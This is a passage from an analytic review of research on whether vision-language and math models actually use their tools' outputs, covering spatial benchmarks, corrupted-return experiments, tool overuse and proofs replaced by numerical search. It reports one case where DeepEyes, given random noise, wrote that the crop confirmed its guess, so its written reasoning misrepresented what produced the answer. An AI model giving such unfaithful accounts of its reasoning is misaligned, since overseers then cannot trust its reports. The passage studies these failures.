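| With specialist tools and planning | 62.7 | 47.6 | 86.4 | 84.8 |

The basic tools were web search, Google Maps and a Python interpreter without internet access. A model with only these could almost never get the satellite data the problems required. The rise from 3.3 to 52.2 therefore reflects access to data much more than spatial reasoning.

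The scoring widens that difference. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the two models under test. It compared the steps the system carried out with a procedure written by experts and gave no credit for answers from memory, so the model alone was guaranteed a zero. A high score means only that the system followed a sound procedure, because nobody checked the final answers to these problems. On CBGB, where final answers are checked, the specialist tools produced a similarly large gain.

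The planning layer makes the model write a plan before it calls any geographic tool, and gives it rules for carrying out the plan. This raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on the expert problems by 10.5 points without changing the tools. Without a plan, the model often tried to look up the answers to questions about floods or wildfires. It started with web search alone in a third of its runs on natural hazards, and in most of those runs it never did any geographic analysis. Planning mostly prevented this, which is an improvement in the model's judgement.

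Planning lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.2 points. Slonim and colleagues suggest that this model followed its plan and the rules too strictly, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was more likely to depart from them by writing its own code or retrying a tool. The loss could be chance, since scores varied by two or three points between runs. On CBGB, where each question has one well-defined answer, planning made no clear difference for either model.

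Models can answer some questions about places without geographic analysis. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.6% without tools on UnivEARTH, a set of 140 yes-or-no questions that seem to require satellite images. The questions came from published NASA articles, so the model could often answer from what it had learned in training.

### Geometry without calculation

A model that is allowed to write out its work can decide whether two lines cross by solving equations, without any direct sense of the figure. Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues tried to measure that direct sense in *NoReGeo* by testing more than 45 models on 2,500 simple problems, such as whether three points lie on one line or which of two triangles is larger. The models had to answer at once in a fixed format, and any answer that included written reasoning was counted as wrong.

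The best model reached about 65% on the multiple-choice tasks, compared with about 74.5% for people. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Because the format was strict, a model could also fail by adding an explanation.

Changing the picture produced the more lasting result. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 51% of the time about whether three points lay on one line when the image showed only labelled points, no better than guessing. It was right every time when the image showed the complete figure with its lines drawn. The question was the same, so the earlier failures were mainly failures of perception, even though a model's image encoder can hold the geometric information needed to answer. Individual scores may be unreliable, because two rows of the published results, for different models and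 formats, are identical in all 13 columns.

### Better perception or better reasoning?

When little reasoning remains after a tool returns its result, the gain is mostly in perception. DA-2K asks which of two points in a photograph is closer to the camera. The depth tool alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 68.1% to 91.6% before any training, the same gain as with all four SpatialCLI tools together. The model only had to send two points to the tool and compare the two numbers it returned, much as SCBench's triangulation task only required calling a library function.

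On MindCube, the pose tool alone raised the same model's score from 29.3% to 44.5%, close to the 47.2% it reached with all four tools. The model still had to combine the camera's movement with what each image showed, so the gain depended on both the tool's measurement and the model's inference. An unsuitable tool could also lower the score, which fell to 52.0% on DA-2K when the model had only the pose tool.

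Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on SpatialCLI-Bench from 66.5% to 91.3% with the same tools, so better measurements by the tools cannot explain the gain. Its score without tools rose by less than five points. This is good evidence that the model's judgement improved in choosing tool calls and using the results. The planning gain for Gemini 3.8 Flash is also good evidence of better judgement of this kind. Such judgement is a form of reasoning, but much of it isn't specifically spatial, since knowing when to stop searching the web, for example, would also help with a legal question.

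The last stage of SpatialCLI's training also appears to have improved the model's own perception. Zhou and colleagues asked the model to predict what the tools would return for 1,000 new examples and scored each prediction's similarity to the actual output from 0 to 100. The average rose from 45.6 to 61.6 during that stage. On DA-2K, which contributed no training tasks, the fully trained model scored 80.8% without tools, up from 68.1%.

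The evidence for better spatial inference is the weakest. The 73.8% on MindCube without tools could come from seeing the scenes more accurately, combining the views better, or being familiar with that type of question. A cleaner test would give the model the correct positions and depths as text, such as those of the door, the chair and the lamp, and ask the question without the photograph. If the model still answered "the chair", a better depth tool would not help it.

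## Does the model use what the tool returns?

A model can call a tool, receive a correct result and give the right answer without using the result, because it may have been able to answer correctly without the tool. The tool log records what the tool returned but not whether the result affected the answer. To find that out, an experimenter has to change what the tool returns and see whether the answer changes.

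*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind on six small open-weight models that can crop and enlarge part of a photograph. Its most detailed results come from V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large images.

### Three routes to an answer

Wang and colleagues describe tool use with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. One of their questions is what a glove in a photograph is made of, with rubber, cotton, kevlar and leather as the options. Three routes in the graph lead from the question and the photograph to the answer.

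Suppose a model is asked what a glove in a photograph is made of. It may answer from the whole photograph, or it may request a crop around the glove and answer from the enlarged image. The call itself may also change the answer, whatever the crop shows. For example, a model that guesses "rubber" and then zooms in might become more confident merely because it zoomed in. A gain from tools is evidence that the model uses what they return only if the gain came from what the crop showed.

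In one run, DeepEyes guessed that a glove was rubber and asked for a crop of the image to confirm it. The researchers returned random noise instead. DeepEyes wrote that the glove was indeed flexible and looked like rubber, and gave that as its answer. The noise contributed nothing to the answer, but someone reading the model's written reasoning would have thought it had.

### Switching the tool off and corrupting its returns

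The simplest intervention is to switch the tool off, which gives the tool gap. Another leaves the tool on but replaces every crop it returns with a random other part of the same photograph. If the model relies on its crops, its accuracy should fall. The table gives the results on V*.

| Model | Without tool | With tool | With random crops | Runs that reached the call limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
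| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with real ones. Thyme did about as well too, but it averaged only 0.1 calls per question, so there was little to corrupt. With random crops, Pixel Reasoner lost 2.1 points on this test and 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, so how much a model relies on its crops can depend on the questions.

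Much of Mini-o3's fall from 87.8% to 23.6% came from runs that used up their tool calls without giving an answer, which counted as wrong. The model often detected that a crop did not match its request and tried again. This raised its average from 2.1 to 9.1 calls per question, and the harness allowed only 12. The fall therefore does not prove that the model depends heavily on its crops.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and made each model answer when it reached the limit. Mini-o3's score rose to 36.6%, so missing answers explain about 13 of the 64 points it had lost. They explain far more for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose score rose from 30.4% to 73.0%.

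Even 73.0% is well below the 84.2% that Qwen3-VL-8B scores without a tool. If the random crops had only deprived the model of useful images, it could have used the whole photograph instead and lost about seven points. The other 11 points of the drop must come from the random crops misleading the model or filling its context with irrelevant images. A drop in score when tool outputs are corrupted therefore shows that the outputs influence the model, but it overstates how much real outputs help.

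The model's score also depends on the kind of corruption. When the tool returned plain black images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops. In one of those runs, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph. A random crop is harder to dismiss because it looks like normal tool output.

### Visual Evidence Gain

Corrupting every return changes the whole run, since each crop affects what the model does next. Wang and colleagues also replaced one return at a time, keeping everything before it the same. They then stopped the run, added the marker that opens a final answer, and measured the probability the model gave each option. The gap *g* is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, so it lies between −1 and 1.

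They measured this gap before the call, after the real crop, and after a crop from elsewhere in the photograph. Visual Evidence Gain is the rise after the real crop minus the rise after the other crop:

(*g*_real − *g*_before) − (*g*_other − *g*_before) = *g*_real − *g*_other

Here is an invented case for the glove question, where rubber is correct.

| Moment | Rubber | Strongest wrong option | Gap |
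|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After a crop of the glove | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| After a crop of something else | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The real crop raised the gap by 0.55. The irrelevant crop raised it by 0.15, which can't be due to the model seeing the glove. The Visual Evidence Gain is the difference, 0.40. An evaluator who compared the gap only before and after the real call would have credited the crop with the full 0.55. In the experiments, each value is an average over three irrelevant crops.

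For DeepEyes, a real crop raised the gap by 0.412 on average and an irrelevant crop raised it by 0.359, so the Visual Evidence Gain was only 0.053. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the corresponding rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the rise from a real crop came from the content of the image. Part of DeepEyes' large rise might come from measuring the gap just before a tool call, when the model isn't ready to answer. That would not affect the Visual Evidence Gain, because subtracting one rise from the other cancels out the gap before the call.

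The value can also be negative. It averaged −0.20 in runs where Qwen3-VL-8B ended with a wrong answer, which means the crops the model requested favoured the wrong option more than random crops did. The model was using the crops in those runs, and they made its answers worse.

### How many runs used the image?

Next, Wang and colleagues classified whole runs. They treated an answer as settled if the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, and they counted an image as helpful if its Visual Evidence Gain was at least 0.01. A run used the tool well if the answer was not settled at the start, at least one image helped, and the model stopped in time. The model stopped in time if it made no further calls once the gap had passed 0.95 and did not reach the limit of 12.

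Qwen3-VL-8B gained 6.9 points from the tool on V*. In the 20.9% of runs that used the tool well, accuracy was 36.2 points higher than without it, which contributed 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points to the overall change. The other runs together reduced it by about 0.7 points. DeepEyes gained nothing overall. In 72.8% of its runs the answer was already settled or no image helped, and it used the tool well in only 7.9%.

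The paper calls this pattern an illusion because a gain in the average suggests that the model generally uses the tool effectively, when most runs gain nothing from it. But the gain is concentrated partly because of how the runs are sorted. A run has little room to improve if the model is almost sure of the correct answer, and it counts as good use only if an image moved the model towards the correct option. We would therefore expect the gain to come from the good-use runs.

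The sizes of the groups are more informative. The published percentages imply the following numbers of runs.

| Model | Runs with a call, of 191 | Answer already settled | Not settled, an image helped | Not settled, no image helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 154 | 56 | 15 | 83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 181 | 125 | 46 | 10 |
| Mini-o3 | 171 | 39 | 105 | 27 |

Wang and colleagues put about 70% of the runs of both DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B in a single category, "Calling Without Looking", but the two models seem to have quite different faults. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly called the tool when it didn't need to, but in the 56 runs where its answer was not settled, an image helped 46 times. For DeepEyes, an image helped in only 15 of 98 such runs. A developer could make Qwen3-VL-8B more efficient by making it call the tool less often, whereas DeepEyes would have to learn to use its crops. The category's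 name is slightly misleading, since the category includes runs in which an image's only effect was to push the model towards a wrong answer.

These results hold up reasonably well under other settings. With the threshold for a settled answer set anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, the well-used runs contributed 7.4 to 7.8 points to Qwen3-VL-8B's gain. On HR-Bench-4K, a set of 800 questions, they contributed 4.4 points of the model's 5.0-point gain.

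Small contributions are less reliable. On V*, 1.9 of Mini-o3's 5.5 points came from runs in which the answer was settled or no image helped. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the answers with and without the tool come from separate runs, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

### Geometry supplied as internal features

Some systems give a model geometric information without a tool call. A specialist vision model estimates the geometry of the scene, and the system feeds its output into the vision-language model as features, which are lists of numbers combined with the model's own encoding of the image. This removes the shortcut through the act of calling, but the model can still fail to use the features.

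*Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the same 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without geometry features. The features raised its score on questions about static scenes only from 49.8% to 50.2%, and lowered its score on questions about moving scenes from 64.0% to 62.8%. The paper concludes that the model mostly answered from the 2D appearance of the images and ignored the geometry.

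Those scores alone don't establish that, because the features might have contained little that the questions needed, and then even a model that used them fully would have gained little. But Zhang and colleagues then hid 80% of the model's ordinary image features about half the time during training, so that it had to get more of its information from the geometry. They also added a gate that controls how much geometry the model mixes in at each position. The scores rose to 51.9% and 66.1%.

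That is some evidence that the features contained useful information that the first model did not use. But the differences are small, and hiding part of the input can improve a model for other reasons. Removing the geometry from the finished model would have been a more direct test.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, ran that test on their own system. They trained a small network to turn camera positions into input for a fixed vision-language model, so that the model could describe, for example, how far the camera had moved and turned between two photographs. They then froze the network and trained the model to answer questions using the network's output. After training, they altered the geometry but kept the photographs, questions and model the same. They ran a similar test on 3DThinker, whose training makes some of its internal features resemble those of a geometry model. Both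 systems answered the 1,050 multi-viewpoint questions in MindCube-Tiny.

| Geometry | GeoReader | 3DThinker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.2% | 62.7% |
| Replaced with zeros | 77.2% | 62.9% |
| Mismatched | 63.1% | 61.5% |

3DThinker answered equally well with its geometric features erased, so it had learned to represent geometry but not to use it. Li and colleagues tested the version from the first of two training stages. The final version, which scores 75.2%, is not public and may behave differently.

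GeoReader did use its geometry. The most convincing evidence is the mismatched condition, which gave the model real camera positions but attached them to the wrong photographs. The model's score fell to 63.1%, below the 68.6% the same model reaches when trained on the same questions without geometry. It relied on the positions enough for wrong ones to mislead it, which is a risk with any plausible but wrong tool result.

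With correct geometry, GeoReader was 20.6 points ahead of the version trained without any, and with zeros in its place it was still 8.6 points ahead. So only 12 of the 20.6 points required the geometry when answering. The rest may come from what the model learned while it trained with geometry, much as SpatialCLI's model kept part of its gain after it lost its tools.

### Calls that were not needed

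Other models, like Qwen3-VL-8B, call tools when they already have the answer. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt each grade-school math problem in GSM8K eight times without tools. They called a problem simple for a model if at least half of its attempts were correct, and complex otherwise. Then they let the models choose whether to use tools.

| Models | Calls per simple problem | Change in accuracy, simple | Change in accuracy, complex |
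|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 0.53 | −6.8 | +29.6 |
| Four models trained to use tools | 1.42 | −3.3 | +10.8 |
| Six general open-weight models | 0.86 | −14.5 | +1.5 |

Averaged over the three groups, the models made 0.93 calls per problem that, by this definition, needed none. They also did not reserve their calls for the problems where tools helped. The frontier models made 0.58 calls per complex problem, hardly more than per simple problem, although tools raised their accuracy on complex problems by almost 30 points.

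The averages combine models with very different call rates. GPT-5.2 made one call per ten simple problems, while DeepSeek-V3.2 made nearly one per problem and ReTool-32B, a model trained to use tools, made about three per problem. All six frontier models date from 2025, so newer models may be better at choosing when to call a tool.

"Needed none" is also a generous label for problems that a model may get wrong up to half the time. Some of the change in accuracy may come from how the problems were sorted, because the same eight attempts seem to have been used both to sort them and to score the model without tools. A model that solves a problem half the time will sometimes get five of eight attempts right and sometimes three. If the attempts were reused, this luck makes the simple problems look a little easier than they are and the complex ones a little harder. The effect could explain part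 of a three-point loss, but not a 30-point gain.

Zeng and colleagues attribute unnecessary tool calls partly to models judging their own ability poorly. In an experiment with 1,024 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, and often made no call on problems that it almost never solved. The researchers then trained models on pairs of answers to prefer correct answers that used few calls. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut tool use by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3%.

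The other cause is a training reward that depends only on the final answer, so a correct run with five pointless calls gets the same reward as a correct run with none. When Zeng and colleagues made the reward also depend on efficiency, tool calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the same kind of reward caused their image models' habits, but they did not train any models to test this. The experiments with a different reward support their explanation for the number of calls, but do not show whether such a reward would also lead a model to make more use of what the tool returns.

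### Is it wrong to check an answer?

Many unnecessary tool calls confirm an answer the model has already worked out. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the AIME. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers match, and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize.

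Qwen3-235B-Thinking counted 90 draws with two matches, 24 with three and one with four, for a total of 115 winning draws. The chance that a winning draw has four matches is therefore 1/115, and the contest answer is the numerator plus the denominator, 116. The model had worked all of this out before it called Python, and Python returned the same numbers.

Su and colleagues looked for this pattern in the runs of a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In 81% of the runs, the model wrote an answer before calling the tool. Those runs took 1.77 times as much computation as the others, by a measure that includes rereading the context after each call. Some of that difference may arise because harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more checking.

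A tool call that leaves the answer unchanged can still be useful as a check. Suppose a model's first answers are right 95 times out of 100, and checking all of them lets it correct four of the five mistakes. The other 96 checks change nothing, but checking has still raised accuracy from 95% to 99%. Checking was reasonable for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, since only 79.2% of its answers on MATH500 were correct even with Python.

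The same objection applies to the definition of a settled answer in the image experiments. Wang and colleagues measure the gap against the answer key, which the model doesn't have. A model can be 98% sure of a right answer or a wrong one, and its confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases. Calling the tool may be sensible in both, but the call would count as unnecessary only when the answer was already right.

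Models may also be following instructions. The sample system prompt that Su and colleagues print, written for a different benchmark, says that the model "MUST use python_tool to verify all calculations". If the prompt for MATH500 had a similar line, the 81% partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

This defence works only if the check could have come out differently and the model would have changed its answer in that case. DeepEyes does not meet this condition, since it treated an image of random noise as confirmation. Qwen3-VL-8B does better, since it often detected a wrong crop and requested another.

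The lottery check was weak for a different reason. The Python code used the same formulas the model had worked through by hand, so it could catch an arithmetic error but not a mistake in the method. A program that listed all 210 possible draws and counted the winning ones would have tested both.

Neither paper reports how often a confirming call led a model to fix a mistake or to abandon a correct answer. Weighing those two counts against the extra resources used would show whether the checking was worthwhile. The losses on simple GSM8K problems are a reason not to assume it was.

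### Testing closed models

The experiments on returned images used open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one operation, cropping and enlarging, so the results may not carry over to frontier models or other tools. The method of altering what a tool returns is easier to transfer. For a tool that reads text in an image, Wang and colleagues suggest returning text from another region, and for a tool that locates objects, returning a shifted box. For a depth tool, an evaluator could return the distance to a different object.

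Outside researchers can't calculate Visual Evidence Gain for many closed models, because those models don't expose the probabilities they give to each option. The other two interventions don't require these probabilities. Switching the tool off requires only access to the model. Corrupting the returns requires control of the harness, which an evaluator has when the tool runs in the evaluator's own application, but not when it runs on the developer's servers. Chen and colleagues' black-image test of Gemini 3.1 Pro was an intervention of this kind on a closed model.

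If the harness can resume a run from a fixed point, evaluators can also approximate replacing a single return. They continue the run several times with the real return and several times with a substitute, then compare how often the final answer is correct. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* branched GPT-5.2's runs in a similar way to compare two methods of delivering a result. Because final answers are only right or wrong, this takes many more runs than reading probabilities, and a small effect on one question would be hard to detect. Averaging the comparison over a few hundred questions could still show whether the model's answers depend on what the tool returns.

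## Does the reasoning stay sound when code supplies the answer?

In the image experiments, some models ignored what their tools returned. A model can also make the opposite mistake and rely so heavily on a correct result that nothing in its solution justifies the answer. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia in a paper that appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They mean that the model uses a code interpreter correctly and the code runs without errors, but the solution offers a numerical search or a few checked cases instead of the argument the problem needs.

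### One minimum, found in two ways

The paper's main example is the minimum-value problem mentioned earlier. Four nonnegative numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* add up to 4. What is the smallest possible value of this sum?

*S* = *a*/(*b*³ + 4) + *b*/(*c*³ + 4) + *c*/(*d*³ + 4) + *d*/(*a*³ + 4)

The model with a code interpreter first noted that *S* is 1 when only one of the numbers is nonzero and 0.8 when all four are equal. A numerical check then gave 2/3 at *a* = 2. The model tried other patterns and random points, found nothing smaller, and answered 2/3.

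That is correct, but a proof has to rule out infinitely many other choices. Here is one that does:

1. For any *b* that is not negative, *b*³ + 4 ≥ 3*b*², because the difference between the two sides is (*b* − 2)²(*b* + 1).
2. The first term of *S* equals *a*/4 − *ab*³/(4(*b*³ + 4)). By step 1, the part subtracted is at most *ab*/12, so the term is at least *a*/4 − *ab*/12.
3. The same holds for the other three terms. Adding all four gives *S* ≥ 1 − (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)/12.
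4. Since *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* add up to 4, their product is at most 4. Therefore *S* ≥ 1 − 4/12 = 2/3.

The choice *a* = *b* = 2, *c* = *d* = 0 gives exactly 2/3, so the minimum is 2/3.

Random sampling is a poor substitute here because *S* reaches its minimum, 2/3, only when two of the numbers are zero. At randomly drawn points all four numbers are positive, so the values of *S* are slightly above the minimum, and the model's answer is a guess at the fraction they approach.

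The tool-free solution that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues set beside this one also has a gap. It uses Lagrange multipliers, a method for finding the points where a minimum might lie, but it considers only the symmetric point where all four numbers are 1, and then checks the cases where some of the numbers are zero. It doesn't rule out a smaller value at an asymmetric point where all four numbers are positive. The paper prints the solution in shortened form, so the full version may have dealt with this, but the printed example compares a search with an incomplete derivation.

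### When a computation is a proof

Another problem from the paper is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a Python script that tried all 15 ways of pairing the numbers, for every starting number *n* up to some limit. The script found solutions at *n* = 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

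The three solutions are right, and adding an upper bound on *n* turns the search into a proof. The largest possible product of a pair is (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5) = *n*² + 9*n* + 20. The smallest possible sum of two pairs' products uses the four smallest numbers and is *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) = 2*n*² + 6*n* + 2. A solution therefore requires 2*n*² + 6*n* + 2 ≤ *n*² + 9*n* + 20, which simplifies to (*n* − 6)(*n* + 3) ≤ 0, so *n* is at most 6. With six starting numbers and 15 pairings for each, 90 checks cover every case, and the script made all of them if its limit was at least 6.

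A finite search is a proof if an argument shows that the list of cases is complete and that the program tests each one exactly. Without that argument, checking every number up to a million is only evidence. One example is enough to prove that something exists, however the model found it, but proving that no better example exists requires a search that covers every case.

The paper's "lame king" problem needs both kinds of proof. The king starts in the top-left corner of a 7 × 7 board and can move to any touching cell that is not in its own column. The task is to find the largest number of cells it can visit without repeating one. o4-mini correctly answered 43. It suggested that a computer search could find a suitable path, but for the upper limit it only asserted that a sharper counting argument exists.

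A short proof shows that the king can visit at most 43 cells. Every move changes the column by one, so the king alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 cells, so a path that starts in column 1 can visit at most 22 cells in odd columns, for a total of 43. A search that found a path of 43 cells would prove that 43 is possible, but it would not rule out 44 unless it checked every possibility.

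Programs can handle infinitely many cases by computing guaranteed bounds over whole regions instead of values at single points. For the minimum problem, such a program could prove that *S* is always above 0.666, although proving the exact value of 2/3 would need a further argument. In other tasks, such as the combinatorial puzzles in *MathConstraint*, search is the natural method, so finding a solution with code does not indicate weak reasoning.

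### How PyMath compares solutions

To measure tool-induced myopia, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is meant to be useful but not sufficient. They used GPT-5 to select the problems from 3,472 candidates, and 1,448 of those selected come from the olympiad collection Omni-MATH. Two of the researchers labelled 40 of the candidates by hand. Among those that GPT-5 had selected, both researchers judged 76.2% suitable, so a fair number of PyMath's problems may not meet this criterion.

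The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on 1,000 of the problems, with and without the developer's own code interpreter, and used four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of final answers that are correct.
- **Preference** comes from GPT-5, which sees a model's two solutions in random order and scores each for faults in logic, assumptions, strategy and algebra. The solution with fewer faults wins.
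- **Missing steps** is the share of steps in a reference solution that do not appear in the model's solution. GPT-5 judges this too.
- **Step score** comes from a small model trained to recognise wrong steps in mathematical solutions.

The last three measures cover only problems where the final answer was correct. Arrows in the table run from the version without tools to the version with them.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tool version preferred (%) | Missing steps (%) | Step score |
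|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
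| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the tool raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while the judge preferred the tool-free solutions by 52.4% to 47.6%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that tools improve answers but weaken reasoning.

### Two headline numbers from two different models

The paper's abstract says that models gain up to 19.3 points of accuracy from tools, and that their tool-free versions win up to 41.5% more often when the judge compares the reasoning. Megagon Labs, where the researchers work, presents the two figures as a "surprising trade-off" in its summary, *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*. A reader would probably assume that some model gained 19.3 points and reasoned much worse as a result.

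No model in the table had both the 19.3-point accuracy gain and the 41.5% gap in reasoning wins. o4-mini had the accuracy gain, and the judge slightly preferred its solutions with the tool. The 41.5% matches GPT-4.1-mini, whose tool-free version won 58.6% of the comparisons to the tool version's 41.4%, or about 41.5% more often. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy also fell by 1.3 points with the tool. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4's tool version won about 42% more often than its tool-free version.

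o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 had by far the largest gains in accuracy, and they are also the only two models whose tool solutions the judge preferred. The other five gained 1.3 points on average, and the judge preferred their tool-free solutions. On these figures, the interpreter either helped with both the answers and the reasoning or did little for the answers and made the reasoning somewhat worse.

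Some of the preferences could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 solved no more than 270 of the 1,000 problems with or without the tool, so the judge had at most about 270 pairs to compare, and a split of 54.4 to 45.6 isn't unusual by chance in a sample that size. The splits for GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are probably too large to be due to chance.

The rise in missing steps is smaller but more consistent, appearing in all seven models. The step score fell in six. If these measures are good, they are the better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

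### How good are the measures?

A solution can be sound and still lack most of the steps in the reference. A complete Lagrange-multiplier solution to the minimum problem, for example, would share almost no steps with the four-line proof above. Even without tools, the models' correct solutions lacked 46.2% of the reference steps, so the measure must reflect much besides soundness. Part of the 2.6-point rise could come from legitimate calculation, if the model uses Python for something the reference works out by hand.

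The two averages may also cover different problems. o4-mini solved many more problems with the interpreter than without it, and the additional ones were presumably harder. If each average includes only the problems solved in that condition, the problems in the interpreter average are harder overall.

GPT-4.1-mini has the highest step score and GPT-5 the lowest, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. The paper acknowledges that step scorers struggle with long solutions and with models that correct themselves. That could also affect the comparison between tool and tool-free versions. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4 repeatedly debugs its code mid-solution. A scorer might count each abandoned attempt as an error, which would help explain why the model's step score fell by 20 points while the judge preferred its tool solutions.

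Two known biases of model judges should matter little in PyMath. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) notes that model judges sometimes favour their own writing, but both solutions in a PyMath pair come from the same model. Judges can also be too lenient. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with 48 human experts on university-level proofs and found that four of the judges scored between 0.18 and 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. If a judge adds the same amount to both solutions, though, its leniency doesn't change which one wins.

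But Gonzalez and colleagues also report that judges sometimes reward persuasive writing that lacks sound logic. A judge might therefore prefer a smooth derivation with a hidden gap to a solution that openly reports a numerical check, even if neither is a proof. The two solutions to the minimum problem differ in this way.

Model judges seem to be more reliable when given narrower questions. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) first used one model to judge whole solutions to olympiad inequalities, and its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. Agreement was much better when they used one judge for the final answer and four others that each checked for a single flaw, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few examples. PyMath's judge, GPT-5, scores four kinds of fault in one pass, so it falls somewhere between the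 two designs, but it is also a stronger model than most of the judges available to Sheng and colleagues.

### Do more calls mean worse reasoning?

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the solutions by number of tool calls, from 0–3 up to 12 or more. For most models, solutions with more calls lost more often to the tool-free version, missed more of the reference steps and had lower step scores. They describe this as reasoning that degrades as tool use increases.

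Harder problems would produce much the same pattern, because they lead to both more calls and weaker solutions. Comparing two solutions to the same problem removes only some of this effect. A run that needs 12 calls on a problem the model can solve alone probably went badly from the start. The researchers did rule out the length and complexity of the code as an explanation, since neither had a clear relation to the number of missing steps.

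Other correlations are mixed. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, runs that used more compute were less often correct, but the difficulty of the problems could also explain this. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), where models write proofs for a proof checker, the models that ran code more often tended to be slightly more accurate. An experimenter could settle this by randomly assigning limits on tool calls for the same problems and comparing the solutions.

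### How common is the flaw, and does the tool cause it?

The strongest evidence that tool-induced myopia occurs is a manual audit. The researchers selected tool solutions that had a correct answer, lost a comparison with the tool-free version and contained an error according to the step scorer. For each model, they took the ten of these with the most missing steps, 70 in all. Two researchers read all 70 and found tool-induced myopia in 38 (54.3%).

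The figure is weak evidence of how common the flaw is in general, because these 70 solutions were the ones the measures rated most suspicious. The measures also had a modest success rate, since 32 of the 70 solutions flagged by three warning signs together did not have the flaw.

The weaker models often used phrases like "let's verify numerically" when they took the shortcut. GPT-5 tended to replace a derivation with the code's result without comment, so a search for such phrases would miss many of its shortcuts.

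The audit did not include tool-free solutions, so it can't show how many of them contain the same flaw. Sheng and colleagues provide part of this comparison. They asked 29 models to solve 200 new inequality problems rigorously, without tools. On average, 43.0% of the answers were correct, but only 5.0% of the solutions had both a correct answer and sound steps. The judges found that 59.7% of solutions generalized from particular examples and 85.0% contained a logical gap.

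GPT-4.1, which is also one of the PyMath models, generalised from examples in 84% of its solutions to these problems. It had no code interpreter, so tool use cannot explain those errors. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), from which PyMath's judge takes its error categories, also found weak proofs to be widespread. The best model averaged about 30% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, and most scored under 5%.

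So models were already treating examples as proof before they had an interpreter. The tool may make the habit worse, and there is some evidence of this in PyMath. When GPT-5 classified the errors in the solutions, errors in logic, assumptions and strategy were more common with the tool for nearly every model, while arithmetic errors were rarer, as expected. The rise in the other errors is harder to dismiss, though it also depends on GPT-5's judgment.

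Models also vary greatly in how often they generalise from examples. Sheng and colleagues found that o3 did so in only 6.5% of its solutions in their tests, so the fault does not seem to be inherent to language models.

### Training a model to justify its answers

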